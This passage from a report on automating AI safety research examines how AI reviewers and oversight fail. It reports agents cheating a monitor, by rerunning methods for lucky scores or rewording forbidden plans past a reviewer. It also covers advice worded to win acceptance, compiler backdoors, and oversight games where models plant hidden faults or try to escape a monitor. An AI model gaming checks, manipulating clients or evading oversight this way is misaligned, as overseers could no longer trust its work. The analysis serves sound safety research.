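The methods that improved safety may also have made the models somewhat less capable. The researchers rejected a method only if the trained model was clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. With samples this small, a method could pass that check despite a drop of 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it would be surprising for all ten scores to fall if the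 methods had no effect.

A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or worded a forbidden plan to get past the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these 39 attempts, and only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for the failure it targeted. The researchers note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might miss more cheating by agents that were.

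#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had published a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

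The comparison was uneven, as the researchers acknowledge. The agents tested about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result, while the people submitted a plan and could not revise it. Taking the agents' best score from about 150 noisy ones also overstates their performance. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability checks. A zero is easy to get on a first attempt because the score is a geometric mean, so a single benchmark without improvement makes the whole score zero.

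On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea were very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. A person might also have found this refinement after a few trials. The comparison therefore shows that easy, repeated testing is valuable, but provides much less evidence about whether agents have better ideas.

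However, 30 searches that began from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents had access to published human research in all 60 searches.

#### A weaker model training a stronger one

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and reached an audit score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is the closest case so far to AI improving the safety of a leading general system. But the agent was optimising for the Petri audit score, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the audit results for the small models, where the searches did not use Petri.

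The researchers do not know whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that their tests only approximate behaviour in real use, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than the people they recruited.

### Research questions without a score

Much research has no score that an agent can try to raise. Kirgis and colleagues gave the central questions from two unpublished papers to agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to GPUs. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

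They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and done nearly all of the engineering without help, but they had given up on good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect the change in data and, when these failed, concluded that no such method would work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

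The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Both agents gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had reviewed early drafts more favorably. The criticism was good but didn't lead to good repairs, partly because the agents treated serious and minor objections alike.

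The AI reviews may look better than they were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues would need to include some good papers to find out how often the reviewers raise false alarms.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software, most of the same problems appeared. The agents also faced a higher standard than those in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where a familiar method could win. On flattery, for example, 98% of the agents' methods there used the same basic approach. Together, the two studies suggest that the same general model can be very useful for improving a measured property but poor at deciding what to investigate.

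The greater danger for safety research is a wrong answer that looks right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents can produce such answers even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. People will know if agents find no way to make the next system safe, but if neither people nor agents notice systematic errors in the research, people may confidently deploy an unsafe system. The risk is highest for tasks where success depends on judgement. These tasks also lack a reliable test for a search to run.

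### Advice optimised for its results

When no test can show whether a proposed change is an improvement, a person usually has to accept or reject it. That person's approval then becomes a kind of test, which the AI system can exploit by persuading them to accept. Drexler argued that developers can remove the incentive to persuade by choosing the right objective.

Let *a* be a piece of advice, including its wording. Let A mean that the client accepts it, and let U be the value of what follows. If developers optimise advice simply for its results, they maximise

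E[U | a] = P(A | a) × E[U | A, a] + P(not A | a) × E[U | not A, a]

E stands for an expected, or average, value. The system can raise this total with better advice or with a higher chance of acceptance, P(A | a). It may therefore learn to exaggerate benefits and hide risks. Drexler would have developers maximise only

E[U | A, a]

This is the expected value of the result if the client accepts the advice. It no longer includes the chance of acceptance, so the system gains nothing by raising that chance.

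Suppose a reviewer can recommend either of two repairs, and that nothing changes if the client refuses (the numbers are invented).

| Advice | Chance of acceptance | Value if accepted | Value allowing for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair 1, described accurately | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Repair 1, with the danger exaggerated | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Repair 2, with the danger exaggerated | 95% | 8 | 7.6 |

A system optimised for results would exaggerate the danger and recommend Repair 1, while one optimised for acceptance would recommend Repair 2, which is worse. Under Drexler's objective, the accurate and exaggerated descriptions of Repair 1 rank equal first. Because the objective favours neither description, developers would still need to check the system's claims. Drexler suggested that the system should offer several options with the expected costs, benefits and risks of each, and leave the choice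 to the client.

Developers would also have to estimate how well the advice would work for every client who receives it, including those who turn it down. Suppose a repair is worth 10 to small projects and 2 to large ones, and there are equal numbers of each. Its average value is 6 if everyone accepts it. If the system words its advice so that large projects refuse, the average among those who accept rises to 10, although the repair is no better. Scoring the system only on accepted advice could therefore reward a different kind of manipulation.

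Competition can defeat the scheme even if developers get the objective right. If companies succeed by selling the advice that clients like most, the market favours systems whose advice is likely to be accepted, whatever they were trained to maximise. Drexler compared this to news, where the stories that attract the most attention are often false. He expected competition to favour manipulative systems unless something effectively countered this pressure.

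Clients can resist this pressure more easily if they can measure results themselves. A maintainer can test whether a patch stops a crash, but a company that buys advice on whether its next model is safe may not learn for years whether the advice was good. Even a developer with no competitors can recreate the problem, for example by training a repair agent to maximise the number of patches that maintainers accept.

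## How reviewers fail through shared errors, tampering and over-reliance

No reviewer catches every fault, so companies add a second AI reviewer, another kind of tool or a person. This helps less than it appears to if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults, if somebody has tampered with a tool they all rely on, or if people check less carefully because an AI has already checked the design.

### Reviewers that miss the same faults

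If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. More generally, if each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is r, then

P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p = 0.1, the probability that both miss it is 0.01 + 0.09r, where r is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same faults.

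| Correlation (r) | Both miss | Faults left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer reduces the missed faults from 100 to 55, when independence would have promised 10.

Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common except the task. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 faults are so easy that nobody misses them, and each of two reviewers misses half of the other 200 at random. Each reviewer then misses 100 faults, or 10% of the total, and both miss the same 50. If their misses were independent across all 1,000 faults, they would share only 10. The correlation is 0.44, and it comes entirely from some faults being harder than others.

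#### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable through "N-version programming". Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. The method assumes that the programs rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption on programs written by people. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

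Of the students' 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Studying at different universities did not prevent shared mistakes, and the student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes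 as others.

Knight and Leveson concluded that voting can be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but not that it is useless. They warned that their result came from a single problem. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

#### The same test with AI programmers

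In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave general AI agents the same specification 69 times, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

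The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

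Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. When two programs in a group of three shared the circle mistake, the wrong answer won the vote.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, also found that failures overlapped across 224 short programming problems and 12 language models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all five programs, the share was only 24%. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. Failures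 also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed, which a programmer most needs a reviewer to consider.

All three experiments counted failures in programs, not faults that reviewers missed. They are still relevant to review, because a reviewer that would have made a mistake itself is likely to approve it. For example, a model that wrongly treats the smallest circle as always passing through all three points will not flag code that does the same.

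#### How alike language models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picking. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

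These percentages show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, whereas r measures how often they go wrong on the same cases. Both matter for review. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others without an answer key, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it shared the error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that allows for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right or wrong together on 82% of questions even if they are independent. The measure starts from the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

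similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models are right or wrong together on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this simple version equals r, so 0.5 corresponds to the 5.5% in the table above. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model gives to each answer.

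Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after allowing for accuracy. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that they showed correlation, not causation, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

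Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite on programming problems, where stronger models had failure patterns less like those of other models. The results may differ because code can be wrong in many more ways than an answer chosen from a list. It is therefore unclear whether stronger models will make better or worse partners in code review.

### Adding a different model

When a company combines several reviewers' answers by vote, the result can be less accurate than the best single reviewer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

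When a reviewer reports a fault, somebody can often check it by reproducing it. The company can therefore investigate any reviewer's report instead of taking a vote, so a fault that only one reviewer finds isn't outvoted. This leads to more false alarms, and people to triage them are already scarce. For questions that nobody can check, such as whether an argument in a safety case is convincing, the company can only take a vote.

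*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 pieces of ordinary work (code modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Both reviewers were general models used in a narrow role.

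But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than a same-model review despite coming from another company. Song also disclosed problems with the data. He excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, and he had no original output for the other same-model reviews. This is a first result, by a single author, on a small set of material.

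Different models can also raise the same false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that five models rejected correct code for the same four kinds of reasons, including requirements that nobody had stated. Three models reporting the same fault is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, and running the program is a much better test.

### Adding a different kind of tool

A language model and a fuzzer work so differently that they miss faults for largely unrelated reasons. Adding a fuzzer to a model can therefore help more than adding a second model, even if the fuzzer is much less thorough. If a model misses 10% of faults, adding a second model that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 5.5% of faults undetected. Adding a fuzzer that misses 40% leaves 4% undetected, provided its misses are independent of the model's.

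This arithmetic uses invented figures, and neither Song nor Nogueira and colleagues compared a second model with a second kind of tool. But several cases already described support the idea. Building the Linux kernel exposed gaps in an AI-written version of `make` that more than 20 AI audits had missed, and fuzzing found two bugs around lean-zip that its proofs did not cover. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review of AI-written code is unreliable unless it has a fixed standard to check against, such as an exact specification and a conventional program that tests for it. It cites work in which AI-written tests had the same error patterns as the model that wrote them, patterns that an independent proof checker does not share.

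Different tools can still make the same error if they share a specification. A fuzzer, a prover and a language model that check against the same incomplete rule will all accept a program that violates the missing part. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, some failures came from an ambiguous passage about comparing angles. Having people write the specification separately from the AI that writes the code would reduce this risk, but Knight and Leveson's students misunderstood the same things even when they worked separately.

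A company also can't easily confirm that its tools fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. If two tools each missed one fault in 10,000 and their misses were independent, both would miss only one fault in 100 million. Nobody could collect enough known faults to check that figure. A safety case can reasonably claim that a second tool helps, but not that the combined miss rate is the product of the two individual rates.

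### Tampering with the tools

Reviewers can also fail together because they rely on the same corrupted tool. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the classic example in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns human-readable source code into a program that a machine can run. Programmers wrote the C compiler in C, so each version compiles the next. Thompson showed how someone could exploit this.

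1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and inserts a back door, such as a secret password that always works. The login program's source still looks clean, but anybody who reads the compiler's source can see the addition.
2. The attacker adds a further piece of code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions.
3. The attacker compiles this version and installs it as the official compiler.
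4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source. Whenever somebody compiles the clean source, the installed compiler puts them back.

From then on, a reviewer can read every line of both programs, or prove theorems about them, and find nothing wrong. More reviewers would not help, because the fault is not in anything they read. Proofs about compiled machine code, like those for the 123 libraries, avoid this problem, but the proof checker was also compiled, and its compiler could have the same kind of fault.

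The problem applies directly to plans like Barstad's, in which a powerful general system writes the tools that people use to check it. If the same system also supplies the compiler, readable source code gives much less assurance about the compiled programs.

#### Wheeler's remedy

In 2005, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a method for detecting such a compiler that he called diverse double-compiling, and he developed it in a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second compiler from an independent source. The second compiler may be slow and may produce very different machine code, as long as it translates the suspect compiler's source correctly and does not contain the same hidden additions.

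| Step | If the suspect compiler is honest | If it is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| The independent compiler compiles the suspect's source, giving a new compiler, X | X behaves as the source says | X behaves as the source says |
| X compiles the same source | A clean compiler | A clean compiler |
| The suspect compiler compiles the same source | An identical clean compiler | A compiler with the hidden additions |
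| Compare the last two results | They match | They differ |

The double compilation is necessary because X will not match the suspect compiler. Two uncorrupted compilers can turn the same source into quite different machine code. But if the suspect is uncorrupted, it and X both follow the same source, so they should produce bit-for-bit identical output when each compiles that source. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its assumptions, and demonstrated it on compilers including the widely used GCC and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted.

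Matching results show only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source. The method also requires a compiler that gives the same output every time, since even a time stamp would cause a mismatch. Finally, it assumes that nobody has corrupted both compilers in the same way, which is more plausible when they come from unrelated groups than when one AI system wrote or modified both.

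Developers can use this remedy for the conventional software in a review process, including proof checkers, fuzzers and the programs that train a network, but they cannot readily use it for a trained network. Training the same network twice often produces different parameters, partly because rounding differs when parallel calculations run in a different order. A mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. Even if an AI reviewer's parameters matched, they would have no readable source code for people to inspect.

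An attacker can write the material under review to mislead an AI reviewer, without tampering with the reviewer's tools. A clean report on an untrusted author's work is therefore weaker evidence than the reviewer's record of catching honest mistakes would suggest.

### People who check less

Many companies keep a person in the process to catch what AI reviewers miss. That person adds less if they check less carefully than they would alone. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that the person's misses are otherwise unrelated to the AI's.

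| Who reviews | AI misses | Person misses, of the faults left | Faults missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | n/a | 30% | 30% |
| A good AI and a careful person | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| A good AI and a person who skims | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| A weaker AI and a person who skims | 40% | 80% | 32% |

Skimming loses much of the benefit of a good AI reviewer, but the company is still better off than with a person reviewing alone. If the AI reviewer is weaker, skimming leaves the company worse off than if it hadn't used the AI.

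#### Evidence that people over-rely

A medical experiment shows how large the effect of over-reliance can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%. The results may not carry over directly to engineers reviewing code, who can run tests to check a suggestion, as the radiologists could not.

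In OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT, people reviewing code with the AI critic caught only about as many bugs as the critic did alone. The teams should have caught more if people had searched as carefully as before and their misses had been independent of the critic's. Over-reliance and shared errors explain this result equally well. People may have stopped looking once they had the critique, or they may have missed the same subtle bugs as the critic.

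*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024) summarises two other experiments, on AI that writes code, with different results. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code but believed it was more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only about 10% more security bugs among people with an assistant. Both experiments used assistants far weaker than those of 2026. Better assistants make fewer mistakes, which also leaves people with fewer reminders to stay alert.

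Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024. The participants generally mistrusted AI suggestions and said they checked them much as they would check a colleague's code. Their accounts are reassuring only if people can judge accurately how carefully they check, and the participants in Perry and colleagues' experiment misjudged how secure their own work was.

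#### What developers want from AI reviewers

Many developers want AI reviewers to advise rather than judge. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed a July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers. Of the 155 who gave substantive answers about quality and risk, 44.5% wanted help generating tests for changed code, and 23.2% wanted an assistant to make a first pass over proposed changes.

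The developers wanted the assistant to link each finding to particular lines, explain it, and stop if it could not determine a change's purpose. They did not want it to approve changes or alter code by itself. One developer wanted it to raise issues during or after human review and not to act as a "red-light / green-light". Another insisted that "you must not have a GenAI system to evaluate itself". Developers set these limits even for tasks they thought AI could plausibly do, because they wanted a person to remain accountable.

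Some of these wishes could encourage over-reliance. One developer wanted the assistant to list what it had checked, and how confidently, so that people could concentrate on other things. This divides the work efficiently if the AI's coverage is good. But if the AI lists "security" after missing a security fault, nobody will look there again. A list of what it did not check would be safer.

The survey records what developers say they want, not how they behave under a deadline. Anthropic's Claude Code team already exceeds some of the limits those developers want by merging low-risk changes without human approval. Choudhuri and colleagues also used three AI models to sort the answers into themes, which two researchers then reviewed. They chose models from different companies to reduce shared blind spots. The models agreed closely, but Kim and colleagues' work shows that close agreement can include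 shared mistakes.

#### Keeping people alert

A person can review the work before seeing the AI's findings. This keeps their judgement independent, but it takes as much human time as reviewing without AI. Companies adopted AI review largely because they lacked that time. They could require this kind of human review for high-risk changes and for a random sample of the others.

A sample has to be large to reveal rare faults. If one in 500 changes that the AI approves contains a serious fault, a random sample of 100 approved changes has an 82% chance of including no faulty ones. A company would need to recheck about 1,500 changes to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty change, and the person rechecking it would still have to notice the fault.

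Planting known faults gives an answer sooner. Anthropic's team already tries to slip malicious changes past its AI reviewers, and a company could test the people who read the AI's reports in the same way. If they catch 70% of planted faults when working alone but only 20% when the AI has reported nothing, the company knows how much they have come to rely on it. The planted faults must resemble the ones the AI misses, which are the hardest to imitate because nobody has found them. People who expect planted faults may also check more carefully than usual.

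## Whether a narrow tool can judge the work of a more capable system

A reviewer can be independent, untampered with and carefully supervised, and still fail because the work is too hard for it to judge. This is a particular worry for narrow tools, since the systems they are supposed to check have much broader abilities. People who think narrow tools can judge such systems usually argue that checking work takes less ability than producing it.

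### Confirming a bug and finding one

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI, Leike (2023) described a language model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in so much code. But if a second model points out a possible bug, people can check whether it is real far more easily than they could have found it themselves.

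Suppose a code base has 200,000 lines, and one function that calculates averages crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. A programmer could read the code for weeks without noticing the bug. If a reviewer names the function and the input, the programmer can confirm the bug within a minute.

Leike thinks the principle that judging work is easier than producing it holds very widely. Spectators can see who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they couldn't build. In mathematics, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computation, but a simple program can multiply the proposed factors and confirm the answer almost instantly.

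Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has summarised the idea as "verification is easier than generation". He and Jan Leike both want AI to help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Leike argued that people can evaluate this research more easily than produce it.

He would extend the method in levels. People can judge level-one tasks reliably on their own. They can judge level-two tasks with help from an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, as when a bug-finding model helps them check a code base. A level-two assistant would then help them judge level-three tasks, and so on. Leike agreed that level two alone would achieve a lot, since it would cover all alignment research whose flaws people can confirm once somebody points them out, but he did not know how people would tell which level a task belongs to. An AI system might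 recognise that a task is beyond its judges and exploit that.

Leike also mentioned exceptions from cryptography, where it is much easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption. Another exception is that multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy if the person who made the number also supplies the factors. A reviewer can therefore make its job easier by demanding evidence and rejecting any work that comes without it, as a proof checker does.

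Bugs are easy to confirm. This is a strong reason to use tools that report faults but a much weaker reason to use tools that approve designs, because no single input can show that a program has no bugs.

### Three separate claims

People often treat three claims about checking as if they were one. Each can be false in cases where another is true.

| Claim | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| Checking is easier than designing | A programmer writes a simple program faster than they can work out what somebody else's tangled version does |
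| Checking is easy | A design takes a year to produce and six months to check |
| A weaker checker is good enough | Checking a design takes less skill than producing it, but still more than the checker has |

Suppose, as a crude illustration, that producing a design takes an ability of 100 and checking it takes 70. A tool with an ability of 40 still can't check the design, even though checking is easier than designing. But real abilities don't fit on one scale, so a weaker tool can be good enough if the checking needs only the abilities it has. For example, a proof checker can check a proof written by a far more capable system.

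### The properties that are hard to check

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people overestimate how well they can check things. He says that if he thoroughly investigated almost any object in his house, he would find that it was worse than it needed to be in ways he had never noticed. Buyers don't notice these defects, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For example, a desk and screen might make him hold his neck at an awkward angle. He would adjust without thinking, his neck would hurt hours later, and finding the cause would take some work.

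He expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI. The work they get will have every property they know how to check, but it will lack some that matter. The plan can fail because of a single property that people cannot check, if their survival depends on it. His examples include whether a system is strategically deceiving people, whether it is building another AI, and whether it will understand "human" or "dead" as people do in unfamiliar situations. He does not rule out handing over most alignment research successfully, but he doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

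One reader who sides with Christiano replied that Wentworth had answered a different claim. A refrigerator with hidden defects shows that checking is not easy. It counts against the claim that checking is *easier* than designing only if people could build a better refrigerator with less effort than it takes to notice the defects. Other readers said that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, who does not think checking is generally easy. These replies are a good defence of the comparison between checking and designing, but a company deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know whether its own checks are good enough.

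The same reader argued that using AI help makes sense even if checking is hard. Suppose people have AI systems twice as capable as themselves and need to align systems four times as capable. If they have failed to align the systems they already have, more research by people alone is unlikely to save them, and if they have succeeded, they will do better with those systems' help. This argument is weaker because people may not know whether they have succeeded. Research from a misaligned system could persuade them to release a more dangerous one when they would otherwise have waited.

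Wentworth had already debated delegation with readers of an earlier post, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). Jonathan Paulson objected that people constantly delegate intellectual work they could not do themselves. Tim Cook, for example, could not design an iPhone, yet Apple makes them. Wentworth replied that delegation usually works because the product is standardised or because other experts can judge it. He gave the example of his uncle, who hired somebody to write a customer-tracking app for his septic business. His uncle could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but had not been able to pick a competent developer beforehand.

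Another reader, DirectedEvolution, proposed that non-experts can successfully delegate a project if they can offer a good enough reward, experts can do the work, and the result is easy to check. President Kennedy did not need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the moon and come home. But DirectedEvolution agreed with Wentworth that nobody yet has a reliable way to check whether an advanced AI system is aligned.

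Narrow reviewers are worth using even if they miss the most sophisticated deception. In the later discussion, a reader pointed out that deception takes many forms and people can detect some of them. If they find simple deception in a model, they learn that their training method tends to produce it, and can change the method or stop. But finding no deception is much weaker evidence, because the system may be deceiving people in a way the tests don't cover. Another participant compared this with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that looked like an excellent investment until it collapsed.

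### Measuring the capability gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. In each of four games, a "Guard" tried to catch or stop bad behaviour while a "Houdini" tried to get away with it. General language models played both roles, so the Guards were narrow only in their task.

For each game, the researchers had many pairs of models play each other and gave every model one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They used Elo scores, which come from chess and are based on who beats whom. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard should win with probability

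p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal scores, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected a game score to stay flat while a model is too weak to play properly, rise with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. Scores in a simple counting game showed all three stages.

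The game most relevant to code review is Backdoor Code. The Houdini receives a short Python program that solves a competition problem, and plants a hidden fault in it. To win, it must meet three conditions:

- The changed program still passes the original tests, which the Houdini cannot see.
- The program gives a wrong answer on an input that the Houdini chooses.
- The Guard reads the code, without any comments, and does not flag it as suspicious.

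The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in *general* ability.

| Game | The Guard's job | Who gains from greater general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out which player is secretly killing them | Both, but Guards gain more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The judge | 51.7% |
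| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a planted fault | Both, but Houdinis gain more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a story that another model narrates | Mainly the monitor | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. Success falls further as the gap grows. According to the online summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, beyond a gap of about 1,000 points it quickly approaches 50% in Debate and zero in the others.

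These percentages are extrapolations from trend lines the researchers drew through the results. The models listed in the summary range from 1,103 to 1,377 points, so the widest gap between any two is 274 points.

In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis won more often because their faults were more likely to work, not because the faults were harder to spot. Once nearly every Houdini can plant a working fault, extra ability might stop helping them, and the Guards' real success rate could stay well above 10%. It could also be lower, because the planted faults were often obvious to people, whereas a real attacker could spread a fault across several files. The models were also following instructions to deceive, and a model with its own reasons might behave differently.

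#### Checking in steps

The estimates already assume that people make the best use of intermediate models. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted Guard for the next. Every step has to work, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final Houdini is 500 points more capable than the first Guard, and the game gives Guards a 200-point advantage over equally capable opponents. Suppose also that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game.

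| Steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Guard wins each step | Guard wins every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 − 200 = 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 − 200 = 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 − 200 = −33 | 55% | 16% |

Two steps are best here, but they improve the odds only slightly. Without the 200-point advantage, one step would succeed about 5% of the time and two steps about 4%. Intermediate models therefore help only if the task already favours the reviewer. Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that failures at different steps are independent, but the researchers acknowledge that errors could carry over from one step to the next.

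### Results from 2026

Later work suggests that the form of the check can matter more than the reviewer's general ability. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested how well Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, could judge from records whether AI agents of the same four sizes had been deceptive. Ordinary language-model judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, and smaller judges did notably worse than larger ones. Asking a judge to reason step by step did not reliably help, because the judge could not detect a false story that was consistent.

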